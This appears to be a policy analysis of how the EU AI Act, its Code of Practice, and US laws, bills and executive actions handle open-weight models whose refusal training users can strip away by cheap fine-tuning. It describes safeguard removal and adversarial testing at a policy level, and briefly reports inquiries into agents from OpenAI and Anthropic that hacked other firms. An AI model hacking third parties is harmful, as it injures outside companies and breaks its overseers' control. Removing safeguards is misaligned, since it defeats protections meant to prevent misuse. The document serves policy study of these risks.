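The EU AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, and companies can't rewrite it as they can their own safety frameworks. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. It doesn't prohibit publishing weights, and no article deals specifically with safeguards that users can remove. How much a safeguard counts depends first on whether the model belongs to the most dangerous class, and then largely on a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how developers can comply.

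### What the open-source exemption covers

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements.

To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, a developer has to publish the model's weights, along with information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data, so the test is looser than the standard definition of open source. Licence conditions could still disqualify a model, as the revenue conditions on Kimi K3 might.

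The exemption is reasonable for ordinary models, since anyone can inspect what the developer has published. It removes paperwork but doesn't affect safeguards, because none of these four duties requires making a model safe. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which is roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. According to one of the Act's introductory recitals, early notice of these models is especially important when an open-source release is planned, because it may be harder to make the developer comply once the model is out.

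### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

Under *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in Meta's framework. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters used for each token, times the number of training tokens. Here is how three invented models would fare:

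| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Presumed to have systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Large | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| A trillion parameters, used a few at a time | 32 billion | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10^24 | No |

The last row is a concern for open weights because several leading open-weight models save computing by using only a small part of the network for each token. Such a model could be good at hacking or biology and still fall below the threshold. It would belong in the class if tests showed high-impact capabilities, but someone has to run the tests and draw that conclusion. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, using criteria that include the model's size, abilities and number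 of users. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes the panel as a body of 60 independent experts.

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". The developer has the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject the argument if the developer can't demonstrate it. A developer planning to publish weights would struggle to do so by pointing to trained refusals, since the altered copies won't have that characteristic.

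*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places further duties on the developer of a model classed as having systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and other cyberattacks. These duties are the same for open and closed models. The article doesn't specify how hard the testers must try, or whether a safeguard counts if users can remove it.

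### What the Code requires of a safeguard

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in much of this detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the working-group chairs included Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report*. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers that sign the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, although following it isn't conclusive proof.

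Measure 5.1 is the most important clause for weight releases. It requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking, taking into account how the developer will release the model. The same refusal training could therefore be adequate on a hosted service, where the company controls fine-tuning and can add filters, but inadequate in a download. The measure's examples of safeguards include refusal training and holding back the weights at first. A developer can't treat these examples as automatically approved, because each safeguard still has to be robust enough for the planned release.

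No number defines "sufficiently," so a developer could claim that several hundred steps of resistance are enough, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, would have to explain why they aren't. However, an appendix lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a possible source of systemic risk, alongside the developer's release strategy. A developer that follows the Code therefore has to consider removability as part of the risk. The glossary supports this reading because it generally defines the "model" to include its most advanced versions with few or no safeguards.

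### How hard the testers must try

The Code's testing rules are stricter than its wording on safeguards. Testers must be at least as good as the relevant misusers at drawing out what a model can do, and the Code lists fine-tuning among the techniques. They must have suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. Such refusals explain why gpt-oss scored zero on OpenAI's long biology questions. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

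But the Code doesn't specify the resources of people who might misuse a model, which is odd because it does so for thieves who might steal unreleased weights. Its definition of outside criminal threats describes a team comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million for the operation. For misuse, developers define the adversary through the risk scenarios they write. A developer whose scenarios involve only novices typing prompts could do much less testing than OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The AI Office could reasonably object that a novice can download a copy that an expert has altered.

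The more a developer's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the Code requires the developer to test it, including with fine-tuning attacks. The developer must also consider how likely the safeguard is to become less effective later. Its safety margin must allow for weak testing, improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment, and people disabling the safeguards.

Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer can show that the model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe, or has searched early for evaluators but found none. In the latter case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty.

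When the Code came out, Özcan and colleagues observed that it treats open-weight models as hard to monitor and relies instead on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users. Some monitoring is still possible, and the Code's examples include watching software repositories, public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Such monitoring might reveal an altered model that people share openly, but would rarely reveal what someone does with a private copy.

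### Comparison with a model already judged safe

The Code includes a limited version of the marginal-risk argument. A developer can treat its model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets these conditions:

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question
- the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences
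- no known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, would materially increase the risk

The developer must also know enough about the reference model. The Code assumes that a developer knows enough about its own models, but for a rival's model the developer needs all the information required for a full risk assessment, including the weights. OpenAI couldn't have met this condition merely by showing that gpt-oss scored about as well as DeepSeek's model.

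Even when the comparison succeeds, the developer can skip outside evaluation and some publication and updating duties, but it still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. A developer also can't easily use its own hosted model to justify publishing the same weights. The benchmark scores would be identical, but anyone who downloads the weights could switch off the filters and train away the refusals, and that known difference could materially increase the risk.

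The condition on reference models is too generous. A reference model must normally have gone through a full assessment, but any model on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can qualify without one if there is no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Allowing minor increases in ability could also let the baseline gradually rise as newly assessed models become references. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. Six months is workable for a hosted model but very late for downloadable weights, which people will have been copying since release.

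Published weights also affect the duty to prevent theft, because a developer doesn't have to meet the Code's security requirements for a model that is less capable than one people can already download. This exemption makes sense if the downloadable model is better at everything, but a model can be worse overall and better at biology. The clause is unclear about which comparison determines whether such a model is exempt.

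### Who signed the Code

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta publicly refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which the European Commission published before enforcement began in August 2026, says that most of the relevant developers had signed.

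The word "most" is less reassuring for open-weight models than for hosted ones. The 2025 list included Amazon, Mistral and OpenAI, which have published weights, but not Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, which together have released many of the most capable open-weight models.

A developer that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the law and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means. Meta, for example, could submit the tests it runs under its own framework. The Commission would then have to judge an unfamiliar method, and it couldn't hold Meta to the Code's more specific clauses, such as the rule on matching what misusers can do.

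### A release whose only biological safeguard is refusal

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code wants to publish the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. It didn't filter biology out of the training data, and its only biological safeguard is trained refusal. The Act and the Code together set this timetable:

| When | What the developer must do | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
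| Within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission | Commission |
| Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release | Approve a safety framework that states how much risk is acceptable | AI Office, within five business days of approval |
| Before release | Complete a full risk assessment, with outside evaluators | The results go into the model report |
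| By release day | Explain in a model report why the risk is acceptable | AI Office, with a public summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| After release | Monitor misuse, report serious incidents and update the report if its reasoning no longer holds | AI Office |

The developer's framework has to include measurable levels of danger. Imagine that it will not accept a score of 20 per cent or more on a test of planning a biological attack, and that it adds a safety margin of five percentage points. The model must then score below 15 per cent. Here are three possible results:

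| Result | As shipped | After testers remove refusals and train the model for harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 10% | Release |
| B | 0% | 17% | Withhold, because the score is inside the safety margin |
| C | 0% | 30% | Withhold |

In result A, the developer can publish the weights because the model wouldn't be dangerous enough to withhold even if it refused nothing. In B and C, the developer could release the weights only by relying on refusal. It would then have to test whether refusal survives fine-tuning, and the published evidence suggests that refusal would fail after inexpensive fine-tuning. If it did, the developer would have to keep the weights private, perhaps while selling hosted access with filters, or retrain the model without the hazardous material and test it again.

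So if developers follow the Code properly, trained refusal should almost never decide whether they can publish a dangerous model's weights. But they have room to follow it badly. The developer in the example chose the 20 per cent limit and the five-point margin, and result C would have passed if it had set the limit at 40 per cent. It must justify both choices to the AI Office, and the model report must compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers draw out everything it can do. That would make it hard to hide how much the decision depended on refusal.

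The bigger problem is that the developer doesn't need anyone's approval to release the model. The AI Office might receive the report on the morning of the release. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it immediately supplies an interim report explaining why it accepted the risk. So the detailed test results could arrive three weeks after the weights. For a hosted model, the delay is only a minor convenience to the developer, since the company can still restrict access. The AI Office could easily fix this for open weights by refusing the extension.

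Many developers offer a model on their own service before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Code requires a new assessment if something seriously undermines the original reasons for accepting the risk, and publishing the weights surely does if those reasons included filters and account bans. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the assessment before making the change available. The argument that publishing identical weights doesn't change the model is weak, because the Code's terms must be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to reduce systemic risk. But the developer doesn't have to give the AI Office the updated report until five business days after the report is approved, which could again be after the release.

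### What "withdraw or recall" can mean for weights

*Article 93* gives the Commission its strongest power after a release, which is to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

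The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the products built on models. Withdrawal aims to stop a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall aims to get it back from those who have it, take it out of service or disable it. A company can achieve both for a hosted model by shutting it down. If it has released the weights, it can do little more than take down download pages and warn the companies it knows are using the model.

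A recall order might still be useful, because reputable European companies would probably stop using the model.

Article 93 could be much more useful before the weights are released. The AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the developer of a systemic-risk model, and the Commission can make any risk-reducing commitments the developer offers legally binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. A developer already selling its model as a hosted service could promise to keep the weights private until an outside team finishes testing it. Since the model is already on the market, the Commission could also try to restrict its further distribution.

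The Commission would have to act quickly, because Moonshot left twelve days between opening Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers and its deadline for publishing the weights. Before it can demand measures that reduce a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern". The developer had to justify accepting the risk before release, but once the model is out, the burden largely shifts to the Commission, which has to make the case for action.

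### Who is responsible for an altered copy

Someone who fine-tunes a model could in principle take on a developer's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, this should happen only in exceptional cases. The guidelines suggest a threshold for fine-tuning of one third of the computing used to train the original model.

Removing a safeguard takes far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. In *Deep Ignorance*, the hostile fine-tuning used 305 million tokens. Against a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same attack would use about 0.002 per cent of the original computing power, and the attacker would need to train on roughly 16,000 times as much text to reach the threshold. The adversary in the gpt-oss study, with a seven-figure budget, would still spend far less than a third of the cost of a leading model.

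The threshold is sensible for a hospital that trains a model to write medical notes, which shouldn't have to do a full systemic-risk assessment. But because the threshold is based on computing power, a person who strips out a model's refusals and posts the result also normally has no duties under these articles, although other laws may apply. The Commission could add a threshold based on purpose, covering anyone who deliberately removes safeguards from a systemic-risk model and publishes the copy. Many of those people are anonymous, so the change would mainly affect the larger distributors.

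The rules therefore apply reliably only to the original developer. Its duty covers risks from the model's use, which the Code defines to include use by other people. The developer isn't automatically liable for every crime committed with an altered copy, but it can't leave foreseeable alterations out of its assessment just because someone else will make them.

### Models from outside the EU

The Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, and its recitals mention direct download as one way of doing so. A Chinese developer that posts weights for Europeans to download is therefore probably covered. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Open-source developers are normally exempt from this requirement, unless their model has systemic risk.

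The Commission may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European staff, customers or assets. Such a company might ignore the AI Office, and the files would stay available to people in Europe. The Commission has more leverage over developers such as Moonshot that also sell hosted access, because they could lose European customers.

A developer could instead exclude the EU in its licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market may then become responsible for the developer's duties. This gives European businesses a good reason to avoid the model, but a licence won't stop a criminal from downloading it.

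SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* reports that the rules become enforceable for existing models in 2027, a year later than for new ones. The weights of those older models will have been public for at least two years by then.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It had said that the AI Office would continue to prefer technical discussions with developers and would use formal powers where those weren't enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent these requests only three weeks later, on 24 August, with extra questions about the Article 55 duties for developers of systemic-risk models. The AI Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers. Companies that build on a model could report a developer that had overstated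 how well its safeguards work through a separate channel, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

The cases that have attracted attention concern incidents at two closed-model companies. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other firms. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act covers such incidents. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month.

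A formal investigation would then come about five months after the July attack on Hugging Face. That may be quick for a regulator using new powers, and the companies can still change their hosted models in the meantime, but it would be far too slow to stop a weight release.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which surveys enforcement news up to 24 November, mentions no action over an open-weight model. Some of the August requests may have gone to open-weight developers, but the AI Office has not yet ruled publicly on whether refusal training is "sufficiently robust" for a model whose weights can be downloaded. Developers would learn more from one decision on a real release than from the Code's wording.

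The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, didn't settle the question either. The law firm Sorainen reports that the law postponed some rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and added prohibitions on AI-made child abuse material and sexual content depicting people without their consent. The Commission's updated text shows no amendments to the articles on open-source exemptions, systemic-risk classification or recall.

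Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results. Such checks are especially valuable before a weight release, while the developer can still withhold the weights. The AI Office could test whether a safeguard holds by rerunning the developer's fine-tuning attack on a private copy of the model, for very little money compared with the cost of training.

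## How the United States treats removable safeguards

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act. The federal government has addressed open weights mainly through executive orders, advisory reports and voluntary agreements, which a later president can withdraw or a company can decline. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and Congress is considering several bills. These laws and bills differ on whether anyone outside the company must examine a model before its weights are released, and few directly address what happens once users remove the safeguards.

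### The 2024 consultation

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, defined "dual-use foundation models" as large general-purpose models that did well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks posing a serious security risk. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards meant to keep users from its dangerous abilities. The order subjected these models to scrutiny but did not ban them.

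The order also told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to consult the public about models whose weights are widely available. The order gave "the removal of safeguards within the model" as its example of a security risk. NTIA published its report in July 2024.

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* weighs three options:

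- restrict the availability of weights for dual-use models
- keep evaluating these models and build the capacity to respond quickly
- accept or promote openness

NTIA advised the government not to restrict weights "at this time", but to preserve the option of restricting certain classes of weights later.

NTIA recommended leaving model weights unrestricted mainly because it lacked evidence. In *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the agency explains that it could not confidently predict what open models would be able to do, and that even with a perfect prediction, the marginal risks and benefits would be extremely hard to quantify. It made this recommendation without concluding that safeguards would hold, even though the order had already named their removal as a risk.

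Commenters also disagreed about how long open models take to match closed ones. This matters because the filters and account bans on a closed model limit access to a dangerous ability only until an open model has it too. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated the delay at about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, counted about eight months between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2-70B. Meta said that no general estimate was possible. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, also thought the delay was hard to predict, because open models depend on money that a few wealthy people can withdraw.

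NTIA acknowledged a gap in its report's scope. It read the order as excluding models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, even though better training was already letting small models match older, larger ones. About 41 per cent of the altered models that 10a Labs later counted on Hugging Face had 3 to 8 billion parameters, so a policy with the same cut-off would have missed them.

### What would have triggered a restriction

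NTIA's plan had three steps. The government would first collect evidence by supporting research and gathering information from developers. It would then evaluate that evidence against thresholds for particular risks. If the evidence crossed a threshold, the government could act by restricting access to some weights or requiring other precautions.

The most useful part was the idea of "leading indicators", measurements that warn of a danger before it arrives. One was the ability of the best closed models, since NTIA expected open models to behave similarly within months or years. But NTIA attached no number to any indicator, so no test result could show that a restriction was due. That was defensible in 2024, when any number would have been close to a guess. It also let the government keep monitoring indefinitely, with the burden of proof on whoever wanted to restrict a release.

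The plan also depended on having enough time. Suppose the government needs nine months to collect evidence, evaluate it and act. If open models trail closed ones by 18 months, as the Center for AI Policy estimated, a restriction takes effect nine months before the dangerous open model arrives. If they trail by 93 days, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did overall in December 2026, the restriction is about six months too late. A government relying on this warning therefore has to prepare its response before the closed model reaches the danger threshold.

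NTIA's plan came close to a real test in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed the kind of jump in hacking ability that a leading indicator should detect. By then the plan had no executive order behind it, because President Trump had revoked Biden's order in January 2025. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable change after Mythos among administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws. So a closed model prompted a federal response, as NTIA had hoped, but there was no agreed threshold for deciding what the response should be.

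### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also part of the Commerce Department, drafted voluntary guidance for developers on managing misuse, known as AI 800-1. It released the first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. In the first draft, NIST asked developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure the risk, and make sure it was acceptable before deployment. NIST also recognised in that draft that a developer has very little power to roll back a release once the weights are widely available.

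In this approach, the form of release affects how much a safeguard counts, much as it does in the EU's Code of Practice. A developer could count account bans when planning a hosted service but not when planning a downloadable release. The draft also recommended that developers watch for misuse after deployment and respond to it, but that advice is much less useful for open weights.

The second draft emphasized marginal risk more, which helped open-weight developers who could show that similar models were already available. Neither draft set a level of danger at which a developer should keep the weights private. Companies could have used the guidance to plan hostile fine-tuning tests, but there was no penalty for ignoring it.

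### California and New York

California's legislature went much further in August 2024 when it passed SB 1047, which applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to assess, before releasing such a model, whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack costing at least $500 million. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

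These duties extended to altered copies. The bill treated a fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the original model unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. By the usual estimate, a model with a trillion parameters, all used for every token, takes about 10^26 operations to train on 17 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on the 305 million tokens used in *Deep Ignorance* would take about 1.8 × 10^21 operations, roughly one sixteen-thousandth of the bill's threshold. The original developer would therefore have had to consider nearly every copy from which someone had removed the refusals.

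SB 1047 did not forbid open weights. A developer could have published a model that stayed below the dangerous level even after hostile training, or perhaps one with a safeguard that withstood it. Publishing a dangerous model protected only by refusals would have been very hard to justify, because it isn't reasonable to rely on a safeguard that people routinely remove. The bill also required developers to be able to shut down a model, but the requirement covered only the copies they controlled. Without that limit, it would have effectively banned publishing the weights of any covered model.

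Opponents objected that developers would be held responsible for what strangers did with their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a different reason, arguing that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones could be equally dangerous. This is a fair criticism of a threshold based on computing power, but it doesn't justify ignoring altered copies. A rule based on a model's tested abilities could have met Newsom's objection and still held the original developer responsible for those copies.

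A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and any developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys the model. The law has no general ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer could report that users can remove a model's safeguards and then publish the weights the same day.

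In the codified text of SB 53, reproduced by Counsel Stack, a "critical safety incident" includes unauthorised modification of a model's weights if it results in death or bodily injury. That wording suits cases where someone steals and alters a closed model. Most open-weight licences let people modify the model, so removing the refusals from a downloaded copy usually isn't unauthorised. Even where a licence forbids it, the modification counts as an incident only after someone has been hurt. Thousands of uncensored copies could appear without a reportable incident of this kind, although a developer would still have to report any catastrophe that followed.

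New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December, Transformer (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was trying to turn the bill into a copy of California's SB 53. She signed it that month after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

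The states had by then largely settled on having companies publish their frameworks, an approach that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as an emerging consensus. Disclosure can work reasonably well for hosted models, because a critic who finds a weak safeguard in a report can press the company to fix it. With open weights, thousands of people may have downloaded the files before the critic reads the report, and the company can't fix their copies.

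### The voluntary federal review of 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme of evaluation and early access for frontier models, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported. Early access lets government specialists test a model and prepare defences against it before everyone else can use it.

The administration completed the framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it. It reportedly covers only closed models, and MacCarthy criticised the omission of open ones. Hashim reports in *A secret AI framework won't work* that the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed freedom-of-information requests for the text and that a group of Democratic senators has demanded access. Hashim argues that publishing it would not be enough and that Congress should take over the job.

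There are practical reasons to start with closed models. In early summer the most dangerous models were closed, and a voluntary programme depends on developers cooperating. Moonshot and Z.ai, which led the open-weight field for much of the year, are Chinese and had little reason to give American security officials an unreleased model. Many officials also want more American open-weight models and would hesitate to slow them down. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* describes the fear that without competitive American open-weight models, the rest of the world will build on Chinese technology.

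A programme that reviews only closed models before release leaves out open weights, where review is more valuable because mistakes are harder to correct. It would also create an odd incentive, because a developer could avoid review by releasing its weights openly, which it can't undo.

The review could include American open-weight models without waiting for Chinese cooperation. Meta sold access to Muse Spark before publishing the weights of a later version, and Amazon is an established government supplier. Officials can also test a Chinese model while it is available only as a hosted service, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was for twelve days. They could not fine-tune it without the weights, but they could measure how it responds to requests and warn defenders before the weights were released.

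It is also unclear how voluntary the programme is in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate proposal to require approval before release as formalising the administration's current approach. If companies already feel they need approval to release a closed model, the exemption gives open-weight models a bigger advantage than they would have under a truly voluntary programme.

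### What the Super Intelligence Force has asked for

In October 2026 Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so it must rely on AI companies' agreement or on other agencies' existing powers. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it told AI companies to report incidents in which their models misbehave.

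Six companies have signed an accord with the White House: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord, signed in September, contained four commitments and no dates. In early December the companies agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
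| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards that the controls must meet |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

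The pledges are voluntary, and none of the five mentions publishing weights. A company has to hire its auditor by the end of December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. Meta could therefore meet every date in the table and still publish the weights of its next model before an auditor had tested anything.

Meta, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia signed the accord and have published weights, and their auditors could decide to examine how well safeguards survive tampering. But the accord leaves out the developers of several of the strongest models that people can download. Amazon did not sign, though it published Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, two days before the White House announced the deadlines. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign either.

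The Force may take up the subject later. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations listed the security of open-weight models among the priorities the Force should adopt. Under the same plan, Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards. Such a body could agree on a common tampering test fairly quickly, since its members would have the models and the engineers. But companies that publish weights and companies that keep them private have opposite commercial interests in how hard that test should be.

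### The FRONTIER Act

Three bills before Congress would give the Commerce Department a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, none would override stronger state laws. This is a big change from two drafts earlier in the year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have blocked state rules on model development for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a September draft that would also have overridden state laws.

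The July text of one of the three bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), relies on disclosure and outside assessment. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced that text, and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Under the July text, publishing weights clearly counts as deployment, because deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy.

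The bill lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, provided the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case, a developer that already hosts a model could not rely on its earlier report to release the weights, and would have to publish a new one with the results of its assessments. The EU's Code leaves this partly to interpretation. Meta's move from the hosted Muse Spark 1.2 to Muse Spark Open is an example of this kind of release.

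However, the new report could appear on the same day as the weights. The July text also does not require developers to measure what a model can do after someone removes its safeguards. The regulator could add such a test, because the bill requires it to set minimum requirements for company frameworks within 180 days of enactment. Until then, a developer could comply by assessing only the model as shipped and publishing the result.

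Duties increase with the size of the developer:

| Tier | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit and registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

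All three tiers apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The trillion-parameter model in the EU example falls below this threshold by a factor of about 35 because it uses only a small part of its network for each token. The regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, more models with dangerous skills would fall below the threshold, and Congress would have to pass another law to include them. Open-weight developers would benefit most, because many of them build efficient models of this kind.

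For the largest companies, the outside organisation would judge whether precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The worked example used a similar rule, and raising the safeguard's effect from 30 to 60 per cent justified the release. The outcome would again depend on how the assessor valued a safeguard that people can remove, and the bill gives no method for valuing one.

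The July text also covers only catastrophic risks, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This excludes ordinary fraud and harassment, the kind of misuse that trained refusals mainly deter. Refusals would therefore count for little in this assessment, and a company that left them out would rarely be penalised.

Existing open-weight models could make the standard easier to meet, depending on which clause applies. Information doesn't count if people can find something similar from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer couldn't excuse its model by pointing to what a rival's model reveals. But help with making a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and that clause doesn't rule out other AI models as public sources. A developer could argue that anyone can already get such help by downloading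 GLM-5.3. The regulator would need to settle this early, because accepting that argument would let developers use each dangerous release to justify the next.

One provision of the bill could improve developers' claims about safeguards by forbidding them from knowingly giving a false impression in a transparency report, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could well violate this rule if it published weights and reported that the model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests, but left out its own finding that an hour of fine-tuning reduces the figure to 2 per cent. The penalty would be up to $1 million a day. A developer that never ran the test would have no such finding to disclose, so the rule could also discourage testing unless the regulator makes it compulsory. Developers could remove details of their safeguards from the public report, but the regulator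 would receive the full version.

### Emergency orders and published weights

Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Representative Trahan, a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding. If the developer requests a hearing, the Secretary has the burden of justifying the order.

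This power could be useful before release, because one provisional order followed by one final order would give the government up to 135 days, enough for the three-month test in the worked example. With a gap as short as Moonshot's twelve days, though, officials would have to start before they had much evidence. A risk that depends on someone altering the model later might also not look "imminent", even though no one could prevent it once the weights were released.

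After a developer releases a model's weights, an order could stop it from distributing more copies and from running the model on its own servers. The order would not affect copies that people had already downloaded. An outside assessor at one of the largest companies would have to tell the Secretary about an imminent risk within 72 hours of concluding that it exists. Regular assessment reports would be due only every six months, and the July text does not tie them to the date of a weight release.

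The AI Kill Switch Act, announced by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), raises the same difficulty more sharply. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut them down. If the duty covered every copy, nobody could lawfully publish the weights of a covered model. If it covered only copies under the developer's control, as SB 1047's shutdown rule did, it would not apply to downloaded copies. Legislators should choose between these openly, so that they don't ban open weights without acknowledging it.

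### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline in November 2026 and later a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

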